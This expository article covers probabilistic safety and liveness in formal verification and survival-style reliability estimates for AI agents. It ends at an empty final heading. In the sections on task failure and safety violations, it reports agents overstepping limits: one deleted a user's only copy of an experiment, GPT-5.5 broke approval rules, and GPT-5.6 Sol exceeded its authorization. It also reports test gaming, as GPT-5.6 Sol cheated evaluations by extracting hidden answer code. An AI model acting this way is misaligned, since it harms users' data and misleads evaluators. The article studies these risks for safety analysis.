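# Probabilistic and Quantitative Safety and Liveness for Stochastic Agents

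## What do safety and liveness mean when behavior is random?

Safety and liveness are the two basic kinds of requirement on how a system behaves over time. A safety requirement is that something bad never happens. For example, a cash machine must never pay out before the customer has entered a correct PIN. A liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, such as a program terminating or every request getting an answer. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977 for reasoning about concurrent programs, whose parts run side by side. It is now standard in formal verification, the field that tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification.

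The original theory left out probability. But wheels slip, networks drop messages, randomized algorithms make random choices, and a language model samples each word from a probability distribution. Agents like these often can't guarantee that a bad event never happens, and a good event may eventually happen on nearly every execution but not on all of them. Some specifications therefore set bounds on the probability of a good or bad event. Others assign each execution a value, such as a cost or a response time, instead of classifying it as right or wrong.

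### Bad prefixes

A run (or trace) is the infinite sequence of states that one execution produces. If an execution stops, then by convention its last state repeats forever. A prefix is a finite beginning of a run. A property is a set of runs that count as acceptable, and a non-random system satisfies the property if all its runs are in that set.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that most later work uses. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning with no continuation in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has a continuation in P. A finite observation can therefore refute a safety property but not a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

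In the proof, the safety part is the set of all runs whose every prefix has some continuation in P. This set, called the safety closure of P, is the tightest safety property that P implies. The liveness part is P together with every run outside the closure, so the two sets have exactly P in common. The second set is a liveness property because any finite sequence either extends to a run in P or has all its continuations outside the closure, and so can always be continued to a run in the set. Katoen (2019), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, illustrates the split with a drinks machine that must serve sprite three times and then serve beer infinitely often. A beer among the first three drinks violates the safety part, but no finite record of drinks can show whether the machine serves beer infinitely often.

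A bad thing happens at an identifiable moment, but a good thing may be an endless series of events, as when a process must make progress infinitely often. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a system that does nothing is usually safe.

### From prefixes to probabilities

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. The probabilities depend only on the current state. Here, the set of states is finite or countably infinite.

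In a simple example, an agent working on a task finishes with probability 0.09 at each step, crashes with probability 0.01, and keeps working with probability 0.90. *Finished* and *crashed* are final states, so the agent never leaves them. This three-state chain is enough to show most of the ways randomness changes the classical picture of safety and liveness.

To assign a probability to an infinite run or a set of runs, one starts with finite prefixes. The probability that a run begins with a particular prefix is the product of the transition probabilities along it. For example, the probability that the agent works for two more steps and then crashes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081. All the runs that share a prefix form a cylinder set, whose probability is that of the prefix. A theorem of Carathéodory, which Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2009) use for this purpose in *Model Checking Linear-Time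 Properties of Probabilistic Systems*, extends these probabilities in exactly one way to every set that can be built from cylinders by complements and countable unions. Some sets of runs cannot be built this way and have no probability, as *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) notes. The set of runs that violate a safety property always has a probability, because a countable chain has only countably many prefixes and the set is therefore a countable union of cylinders, one for each bad prefix.

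For the agent, "crashes eventually" is the union of "crashes at step 1", "crashes at step 2" and so on. These events exclude one another, so their probabilities add:

0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1.

The same sum with 0.09 in front gives 0.9 for "finishes eventually". That leaves probability zero for the run on which the agent works forever. This run is possible, since each of its steps has probability 0.9, but its first n steps together have probability 0.9^n, which tends to zero.

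A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice to a Markov chain. In each state, an agent or an adversary picks an action, and the next state is drawn from a distribution that depends on the current state and the action. A policy (often called a "strategy" or "scheduler" in the literature) is a rule for picking actions, which may be randomized and may depend on the whole history. Fixing a policy removes the choice and leaves a Markov chain, so the construction above applies, with the policy's probabilities as extra factors in each product.

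Baier and colleagues use the Monty Hall game as an example. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with a goat behind it, and the contestant may keep the first door or switch. Always switching wins the car with probability 2/3, and always keeping wins it with probability 1/3. A third policy keeps the door exactly when the car is behind it and wins with probability 1. The model allows this policy because its states record where the car is, but no contestant could follow it without seeing the car. The maximum probability over all policies can therefore be higher than what an agent that sees only part of the state can achieve.

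If the agent being designed makes the choices, the task is to find one policy that meets the requirement. If the choices represent an unknown environment, the requirement must hold under every policy.

### Temporal formulas

Writing a property out as a set of infinite sequences is impractical, and verification uses logics instead. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Manolios and Trefler trace to Amir Pnueli, describes single runs. Three of its formulas cover the agent:

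- G ¬crashed ("always not crashed"), a safety property;
- F finished ("eventually finished"), a liveness property;
- ¬crashed U finished ("not crashed until finished"), which is the conjunction of "no crash before finishing" and "finishes eventually", and so has a part of each kind.

An LTL formula is true or false of a run and contains no probabilities. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, puts a probability bound around a temporal formula and so makes a statement about a state. Baier, Katoen and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, give this requirement for a communication protocol:

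P≤0.001(F error)

It holds in a state if a run that starts there reaches an error with probability at most 0.001. Bounds can also nest, as in another of their requirements:

P=1(G(try → P≥0.9(X delivered)))

Here X means "at the next step". The formula means that, with probability one, whenever the protocol tries to send a message, the chance that the next step delivers it is at least 0.9. The 0.9 bound depends on all the possible continuations from a given moment, and a single run contains only one of them. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) therefore classifies PCTL formulas using whole trees of possible futures.

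*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property of an LLM agent's plan as a formula in a temporal logic such as LTL or PCTL, and evaluates it on the finite trace that the plan induces. An "eventually" formula is either true or false by the end of a finite trace, so part of the classical difference between safety and liveness disappears.

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) treat text generation itself as a Markov chain. Each state is a string, and each transition appends a token (a word or piece of a word). The full chain would be enormous, so at each step they keep only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.9 or a maximum number such as three. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state that represents every other text. A standard model checker then computes,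 for instance, the probability of reaching a biased text within a fixed number of tokens. The result is exact for the reduced chain, but the language model itself may produce biased text more often. If the reduction keeps exactly 0.9 of the probability at every step, the ten-token texts that the checker examines account for only about 35 percent of the total probability. A computed probability of zero for biased text would not show whether the other 65 percent includes any.

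### Four modes of satisfaction

A non-random system either has a run outside the property or does not. A random system can satisfy a property in several ways, and Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, defines the four that matter most. A system satisfies a property *surely* if every possible run belongs to it. The sizes of the probabilities then play no role, and one may as well imagine that an adversary decides the outcome of each random step. It satisfies the property *almost surely* if the probability is 1, *with positive probability* if it is above 0, and *with probability at least p* if it reaches the bound p. The working agent shows how these come apart:

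| Requirement on the agent | Surely | Almost surely | With positive probability | With probability at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never resumes work after stopping | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It eventually stops (finished or crashed) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| It eventually finishes | no | no | yes | yes |
| It never crashes | no | no | yes | yes |

Engineers may want two guarantees at once, such as a modest level of performance whatever the environment does and a better level with probability one when the environment follows its normal random behavior. Gaba points out that having a separate policy for each guarantee is not enough, because the policy that secures one may violate the other.

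### Why "almost surely" adds nothing for safety

In the table, only the second requirement separates "surely" from "almost surely", and it is a liveness property. No safety property can separate them in a chain with countably many states. If a possible run violates a safety property, it has a finite bad prefix. Each transition in that prefix has positive probability, so the whole prefix does too. Every run that starts with the prefix violates the property, so the probability of violation is also positive. A safety property therefore holds almost surely exactly when it holds on every possible run. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) use this equivalence in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* to reduce almost-sure safety to a question about which transitions are possible, regardless of their exact probabilities.

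The argument depends on countability. If an agent's first step is to draw a real number uniformly between 0 and 1, then "it never draws exactly 0.5" is a safety property that holds almost surely but not surely, because 0.5 is a possible draw with probability zero.

The argument fails for "eventually", because a run can violate it without having a bad prefix. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The run on which it lands tails forever is possible and violates "eventually heads", but none of its prefixes is bad, since heads may still come on the next toss. The probability of n tails in a row is (1/2)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so "eventually heads" holds almost surely but not surely. Communication protocols depend on almost-sure guarantees like this one. Baier, Größer and Ciesinski describe a protocol that resends a message until it arrives, where each attempt succeeds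 with probability 0.9. It doesn't terminate on every run, but it terminates with probability one, and a more useful guarantee is that the message arrives within three attempts with probability 0.999.

A card game from Chatterjee and colleagues shows the same gap when the agent has something to find out. Someone removes one card from a deck of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired, and wins by naming the missing card. A player who answers only after seeing all 51 remaining cards wins with probability 1, although in some possible runs one of those cards never appears. Suppose instead that someone adds a duplicate card and the player must name it. The best plan is to sample for a long time and name the most frequent card. Longer sampling brings the probability of winning as close to 1 as the player likes, but never to 1. This is *limit-sure* satisfaction.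 In a single finite MDP, limit-sure and almost-sure satisfaction coincide for omega-regular properties, which are those a finite automaton can recognize and include everything LTL can express. They differ in the card game because the player does not know which of several MDPs is the real one.

The complement of a safety property is a co-safety property, such as "eventually finished". Whenever a run satisfies a co-safety property, some finite prefix is enough to show this. For co-safety properties, "possible" and "with positive probability" mean the same thing, because if a possible run reaches the goal, the prefix that gets there has positive probability. For safety properties they can differ. For example, an endless run of fair coin tosses without heads is possible but has probability zero.

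Requiring a property to hold with probability one, rather than on every run, weakens a liveness requirement, often harmlessly, but does not weaken a safety requirement. If an agent has any possible route to disaster, however contrived, its designers must either remove the route or accept a bound below 1 on the probability of staying safe.

### What the first n steps reveal

Lamport, quoted by Katoen, remarked that liveness is "always an approximation to the property we really care about". A program that terminates after a million years satisfies the liveness requirement that it eventually terminate, but nobody wants such a program. With probabilities, we can ask directly how likely an agent is to stay safe until a deadline, or to reach a goal by then. A later deadline never raises the first probability and never lowers the second.

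Every run that reaches the goal within n steps also reaches it within n + 1 steps, so the probability of success by step n never decreases as n grows. Its limit is the probability of ever reaching the goal. Every run that is safe for n + 1 steps is also safe for the first n, so the probability of staying safe for n steps never increases, and its limit is the probability of staying safe forever. For the working agent, the probability of finishing within n steps is 0.9(1 − 0.9^n), and the probability of crashing within n steps is 0.1(1 − 0.9^n).

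| Steps n | Finished | Crashed | Still working | No crash so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.586 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.935 |
| 20 | 0.791 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.912 |
| 50 | 0.895 | 0.099 | 0.005 | 0.901 |
| no limit | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.900 |

"Eventually finishes" and "never crashes" both have probability 0.9. As the number of steps grows, the probability that the agent has finished rises toward 0.9, and the probability that it has not crashed falls toward 0.9. The two properties still differ as sets of runs, because "never crashes" also includes the single run, of probability zero, on which the agent works forever.

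A finite calculation can prove different claims depending on whether its values approach the true probability from below or above. The usual algorithms compute the n-step probabilities for increasing n and stop when they hardly change. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (2008), which covers the harder case of two players moving at the same time, notes that such methods give only lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal and only upper bounds on the probability of staying safe. In the example, ten steps are enough to prove that the agent finishes with probability at least 0.5, because the probability that it has finished by then is 0.586. Seven steps are enough to refute the claim that it stays safe with probability at least 0.95. But no value in the last column proves the true claim that it stays safe with probability at least 0.9, because later values could still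 fall below 0.9.

An agent that has finished can no longer crash, so the probability of having finished is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. After 50 steps, the two columns put the answer between 0.895 and 0.901. These bounds converge only because the agent almost surely stops. If an agent keeps working and risks a crash at every step, this method gives no useful lower bound, and the falling column may still drop a long way.

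## Why does a small risk per step become near-certain failure?

How far the probability of staying safe drops depends on the hazard, which is the probability that the agent fails at the next step, given that it has not failed so far. Take an agent that never stops, such as a program that manages a warehouse for years. If its hazard is a constant p, it survives one step with probability 1 − p, two steps with probability (1 − p)², and n steps with probability

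S(n) = (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.0001, the agent has a 99 percent chance of surviving 100 steps. Its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 37 percent, and after 46,050 steps it falls below 1 percent. For small p, the survival probability is very close to e^(−pn), which depends only on the product of hazard and running time. An agent with a hundredth of the hazard therefore takes about a hundred times as long to reach the same probability of failure.

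A formula of this kind holds even if the steps are not independent. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of surviving n steps equals (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), where h_t is the hazard at step t. Correlations between steps affect this chance only by changing the hazards.

### Hazards that shrink over time

An agent might become safer as it runs, for instance because engineers keep fixing its faults. Suppose that each hazard hₜ is below one and depends only on the time t. Then the agent has a positive probability of surviving forever if and only if the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite.

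Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), the chance of surviving n steps is at most e^(−(h₁ + … + hₙ)), which tends to zero if the sum of the hazards grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some step N add up to less than 1/2. The probability of a later failure is at most that sum, so an agent that gets past step N has a better than even chance of surviving forever. It gets past step N with positive probability because each of the first N hazards is less than 1.

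Hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum. The chances of surviving each step are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, …, or (1·3)/(2·2), (2·4)/(3·3), (3·5)/(4·4), …. Multiplying them cancels most of the factors and leaves (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)) as the chance of surviving n steps. This tends to 1/2, so half of such agents never fail.

Hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite. The probability of surviving n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero as n grows. An agent with these hazards therefore fails almost surely, although its average time until failure is infinite.

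In practice, the hazard also depends on what the agent has done and seen. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves one half of the criterion for that case. If the hazard at step t is at least some number ε_t after every safe history, and the ε_t sum to infinity, then a violation almost surely happens. The proof does not assume that the agent's outputs or tasks are independent.

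### A region where failure is impossible

In a Markov chain with finitely many states, an agent has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if it can reach a region from which failure is impossible. Suppose there is no such region, so every state has a path to failure. If the chain has N states, the shortest such path from each state takes fewer than N steps and has positive probability. Let q be the smallest of these probabilities. Wherever the agent is, it fails within the next N steps with probability at least q. Its chance of surviving k blocks of N steps is therefore at most (1 − q)^k, which tends to zero as k grows.

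In an MDP, the corresponding region is a safe end component, a set of safe states and actions in which a policy can keep the process forever while visiting every state in the set. Under any policy in a finite MDP, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often almost surely form an end component. A run that never fails therefore almost surely settles in a safe end component, so the maximum probability of staying safe forever equals the maximum probability of reaching a safe end component without failing first.

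A safety bound over unlimited time thus also requires some probability of reaching a risk-free region. This helps with proofs, because calculations over n steps give lower bounds on the probability of reaching a region. It also makes the guarantee fragile, because the risk-free region may not exist if a transition probability assumed to be zero is even slightly positive. The argument requires a finite number of states. The agent with hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … can stay safe forever without a risk-free region, but its chain needs a new state for every step.

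The agent from the earlier example stays safe forever with probability 0.9 because it faces no further risk once it reaches *finished*. If it instead receives a new task whenever it finishes one, it still crashes on each task with probability 0.1, but it never reaches a state where the risk ends. It survives ten tasks with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and fifty tasks with probability about 0.005. Its probability of staying safe forever is zero. The liveness requirement that it keep finishing tasks forever also has probability zero, because the agent can't finish any tasks after it crashes.

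### Dividing a lifetime risk budget

A failure bound of "one in 10,000" needs a unit, such as a step, a task or a year. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps per task, performs 1,000 tasks a year and runs for ten years. For each unit, the table shows the lifetime risk if the hazard is exactly 0.0001, and the bound that would keep that risk to about 1 percent.

| Unit of the bound | Units in ten years | Lifetime risk at 0.0001 per unit | Bound for a 1 percent lifetime risk |
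|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1,000,000 | almost 100 percent | 0.00000001 |
| Task | 10,000 | 63 percent | 0.000001 |
| Year | 10 | 0.1 percent | 0.001 |
| Lifetime | 1 | 0.01 percent | 0.01 |

The last column divides the lifetime budget evenly. This is safe even if failures are correlated, because the probability of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities.

Dividing the risk budget evenly does not work for an agent with no planned end date, because any fixed yearly allowance eventually adds up to more than the budget. The allowances must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. One schedule gives year k a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget, and these fractions add up to 1. With a total budget of 1 percent, the agent may use 0.5 percent in the first year, 0.17 percent in the second and 0.009 percent in the tenth.

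An operator who restarts the schedule after each safe year allows a 0.5 percent risk of failure every year. If the agent's actual risk is that high each year, it will almost surely fail eventually.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how the success rate of AI agents falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent runs.

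Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant hazard could explain METR's early results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. On this hypothesis, a task is a chain of subtasks, failing any one fails the task, and the agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The 50 percent horizon T₅₀ is then a half-life, and the agent completes a task of length t with probability (1/2)^(t/T₅₀). Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work.

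Under the hypothesis, an agent's 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon is about 1/70 of its 50 percent horizon. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon at 15 minutes and its 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord also judged that exponential curves fitted the data about as well as METR's curves, which have one more parameter, but he did not test this formally.

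Ord has since changed position and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in which hazards fall over the course of a task. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is (1/2)^((t/T₅₀)^κ). The hazard is constant if κ = 1 and falls if κ is smaller. *The Half-Life Tax* gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans, and says the constant-hazard and Weibull curves fit the available data about equally well.

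The curves differ greatly outside the middle range. On a task eight times as long as the 50 percent horizon, a constant hazard gives a success rate of 0.4 percent, while κ = 0.7 gives 5 percent. On short tasks, the constant hazard gives the higher success rate. Its 99 percent horizon is about 1/70 of the 50 percent horizon, compared with about 1/420 for κ = 0.7. Both curves still approach zero as tasks get longer, because the total Weibull hazard grows in proportion to t^κ, which has no upper limit for any positive κ.

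A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the average hazard fall even if agents don't get more careful as they work. Suppose half of all tasks carry a hazard of 0.1 per step and the other half 0.001. The average hazard starts at about 0.05. After 50 steps, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks and the average is about 0.0015, although no single task has become safer. METR's data contain a similar mix. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

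Tests on other data give the half-life hypothesis partial support. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analyzed 3,840 AI attempts at 50 computational mathematics problems. They sorted the problems into six groups by the times of the five fastest human solvers and fitted an exponential curve to the groups' average success rates. Across 22 AI configurations, the curve explained a median of 92 percent of the variation between groups, and half-lives ranged from 0.12 to 4.07 hours. But each curve is fitted to at most six points, and the analysis drops groups with no successes. These problems also often depend on one mathematical insight, so a good fit is weak evidence for a long chain of equally risky steps.

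Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clearer departure from the hypothesis when they reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, so the risk of failure does not accumulate at a constant rate per minute of human time. If it did, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 0.9^15, or 21 percent, of 30-minute tasks.

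*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published METR's newest measurements on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the task lengths could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

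If a model's 50 percent horizon is 40 hours, its 99 percent horizon is about 35 minutes under a constant hazard and about 6 minutes under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.7. METR does not report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Under Ord's original hypothesis, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the hazard per minute of human work halves every 3.6 months. If this continued forever with a constant workload, the total hazard would be finite, equal to about 5.2 months of hazard at today's rate. But if users doubled their workload each time the hazard per minute halved, the monthly hazard would stay the same and the total would be infinite.

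### Errors that cluster

The survival figure of 0.5 percent after fifty tasks assumes that each task carries a 10 percent risk of a crash, even for an agent that has survived all the earlier ones. Suppose instead that one agent in ten has a flaw that makes it crash on its first task, and the other nine never crash. The risk on the first task is still 10 percent, but 90 percent of the agents survive fifty tasks.

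Repeated attempts by real agents are correlated. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a benchmark of retail tasks on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, eight in a row would succeed about 2 percent of the time. The actual figure was 25 percent. The paper's own 23,392 runs of ten open models also showed that attempts were not independent. The extra risk from longer tasks varied by domain. From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

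Errors also cluster within a run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs with steps labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent.

The chance of a run with no mistakes depends only on the risk of a mistake after a correct step. At 3.0 percent per step, an agent completes 28 steps, the average length of the software runs, without a mistake about 43 percent of the time. With these transition rates, about 4.8 percent of all steps are wrong in the long run. Using that average in the survival formula would give only 25 percent, because it counts errors that follow an earlier error as new risks.

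Overall, agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of the runs that contained a first mistake, but the rate was 72 percent in software engineering and 19 percent in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, since a failing software test exposes an error even when the agent has overlooked it. If a software agent makes no mistakes in 43 percent of runs and recovers in 72 percent of the others, it would succeed about 84 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because many failed runs had no single turning point.

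*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that a constant hazard, or chance of failure per step, gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, based on 10,664 runs of nine older models on synthetic tasks. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, but this is compatible with a constant hazard because the accuracy figures include steps taken after an earlier mistake and the hazard does not. In some cases, however, no constant hazard fits. On a task that required following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87 percent of the time with 8 steps. A constant hazard would therefore predict 76 percent with 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13 percent.

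Early mistakes can also persist when several agents work together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18 percent of the way through the run. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it cannot show how often such systems recover.

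### Failing a task and violating a safety requirement

Recovery helps an agent meet the requirement that it eventually finish, because a mistake only delays success, but it cannot undo the violation of a safety requirement. Wang and colleagues contrast a badly formed command, which an agent can correct, with an unauthorized disclosure, which is a safety failure whatever the agent does next. For safety, the survival formula therefore needs the hazard of a first violation, which task failure rates do not provide.

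The two kinds of failure can occur separately. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, 75 percent of them irreversible. In one run that the benchmark counted as a success, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. Breaking rules can even raise a measured success rate. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated runs where it cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

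Shen and colleagues measured how often an agent breaks a user's rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email, when the user returns to the task after a long, harmless conversation. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4 percent of cases, compared with 1.0 percent when the user restated the rule in the new request. If every such occasion carried these risks independently, the chance of at least one violation in ten occasions would be 73 percent without the reminder and 10 percent with it. The experiment does not show that a violation is certain in the long run, because the theorem requires a lower bound on the hazard after every safe history, and 12.4 percent is an average over cases, some of which may carry no risk.

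A measured rate of zero also doesn't rule out a high long-run risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorization when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, compared with 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Even 1,000 independent trials without a violation would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a 0.3 percent chance of a violation per task. An agent with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through its next 1,000 tasks without a violation.

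## Which probabilistic requirements are safety and which are liveness?

No single run can violate a requirement such as "the agent crashes with probability at most 0.1", because the bound allows some runs to crash. The classical definitions of safety and liveness rely on bad prefixes of single runs, so they don't apply to probability bounds. Katoen and colleagues adapted them by replacing the run with the tree of all possible runs.

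### Trees in place of runs

A probabilistic tree has one node for each possible finite history of a Markov chain. Each node has the labels of the last state in its history, such as *working* or *crashed*, and each branch has the probability of that step. The agent in the running example finishes, crashes or keeps working at each step, so the root of its tree has three branches. The *working* node below the root has three more with the same probabilities, and so on forever. A property is now a set of infinite trees, and a chain satisfies the property if its tree is in the set.

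A finite-depth tree serves as a prefix. If the agent's tree is cut after two steps, the agent has finished with probability 0.171, has crashed with probability 0.019 and is still working with probability 0.81. These exact probabilities must come from a model of the agent, because watching it run many times gives only estimates.

The definitions then read as follows:

- P is a *safety* property if every tree outside P has a finite-depth prefix that no tree in P extends.
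- P is a *liveness* property if every finite-depth tree has an extension in P.
- The *closure* of P, written cls(P), is the set of all trees whose every finite-depth prefix has an extension in P.

An extension may continue from the leaves in any way. The agent in the example stays in *crashed* once it gets there, but a tree in which *finished* follows *crashed* still counts as an extension, because the definitions classify requirements, not agents.

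### The decomposition theorem

As with runs, every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property:

P = cls(P) ∩ (P ∪ complement of cls(P)).

The equation holds because cls(P) contains P, as every tree in P extends all of its prefixes. Intersecting cls(P) with P therefore gives P, and intersecting cls(P) with its complement gives the empty set.

To see that cls(P) is a safety property, take a tree outside it. Some finite-depth prefix of this tree has no extension in P. No tree in cls(P) can extend that prefix either, because every finite-depth prefix of a tree in cls(P) has an extension in P.

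The other set is a liveness property for the same reason as with runs. If a finite-depth tree has no extension in P, all its extensions lie outside the closure and so belong to the set.

A tree that violates P is missing from exactly one of the two sets, because every tree outside the closure belongs to the liveness set. Some finite depth reveals the violation if the tree is missing from the closure, and no finite depth does if it is missing from the liveness set. Katoen and colleagues state in a theorem that a property is a safety property exactly when every chain that violates it has a finite-depth counterexample, and a liveness property exactly when no chain that violates it has one. A finite set of crashing paths is a counterexample to an upper bound on the probability of a crash if the paths' probabilities add up to more than the bound, and algorithms exist for finding such sets.

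### Classifying the common bounds

The requirement that "a until b" holds with probability at most 0.5, written P≤0.5(a U b), is a safety property. If a chain violates it, the probability of satisfying a U b within n steps rises to a limit above 0.5 as n grows. It therefore exceeds 0.5 at some finite n, and no continuation from that depth can lower it.

"Eventually b with probability at least 0.5", or P≥0.5(F b), is a liveness property because any finite-depth tree can be extended so that every path reaches a state where b holds, which makes the probability 1.

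The requirement "a until b with probability at least 0.5" is neither safety nor liveness, because a chain can violate it in two ways. An agent that works forever without finishing or crashing violates "not crashed until finished with probability at least 0.5", but after any finite number of steps it could still finish. An agent that crashes on its first step with probability 0.6 also violates the requirement, and that one step is enough to show it. Katoen and colleagues note that a liveness fragment of PCTL from 2005 includes formulas of this kind, which their own definitions exclude.

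Whether a probabilistic requirement is safety or liveness depends on the direction of its bound as well as its temporal operator. "Keeps working forever with probability at most 0.1" is a liveness property because it means the same as "eventually stops working with probability at least 0.9". Any requirement that depends only on the first k steps is a safety property, since a cut at depth k is enough to decide whether it holds. "The message arrives within three attempts with probability at least 0.999" is therefore safety, whereas "the message eventually arrives with probability one" is liveness.

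The table applies these rules to the running example and adds the bounds that mention only probability zero or one.

| Requirement | Kind | True of the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| P≤0.1(F crashed) | safety | yes |
| P≥0.9(F finished) | liveness | yes |
| P≥0.9(¬crashed U finished) | neither | yes |
| P<0.1(F crashed) | neither | no |
| P=1(G ¬crashed) | safety | no |
| P=1(F finished) | liveness | no |
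| P>0(F finished) | liveness | yes |
| P>0(¬crashed U finished) | neither | yes |
| P>0(G ¬crashed) | neither | yes |

The requirement in the last row, P>0(G ¬crashed), is neither safety nor liveness, even though "never crashes" is the standard example of safety. The agent that receives a new task whenever it finishes one violates the requirement, because its probability of never crashing is zero. But at every finite depth it has some chance of not having crashed yet, and it would keep that chance if it carried no risk from then on. So no cut is enough to show a violation, and the requirement is not safety. It is not liveness either, because an agent that crashes at the start can't satisfy it.

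### Why a strict bound is not safety

The agent crashes with probability exactly 0.1, so it satisfies "crashes with probability at most 0.1" but violates "crashes with probability below 0.1". The violation cannot be established at any finite depth, because at every cut the probability that the agent has already crashed is still less than 0.1. If every run that is still working then finishes at the next step, the resulting extension of the cut satisfies the strict bound.

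If an agent violates the non-strict bound, its crash probability exceeds 0.1, so its probability of crashing within n steps must exceed 0.1 for some n. An agent can also violate the strict bound with a crash probability of exactly 0.1, and then the n-step probabilities may approach 0.1 without ever reaching it. Requiring a positive probability of never crashing has the same defect, because it means requiring a crash probability strictly below 1.

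Designers can avoid the problem by choosing a slightly lower non-strict bound, such as "at most 0.099". "Below 0.1" is equivalent to the infinite disjunction "at most 0.09, or at most 0.099, or at most 0.0999, …". Each of these is a safety property, and so is any finite disjunction of them, but an infinite disjunction need not be.

When a strict lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal holds, such as "above 0.8", checking the agent's runs up to some finite depth is enough to confirm it. The non-strict bound "at least 0.8" may not be confirmable at any finite depth, because the probability may reach 0.8 only in the limit.

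### Splitting a formula into two halves

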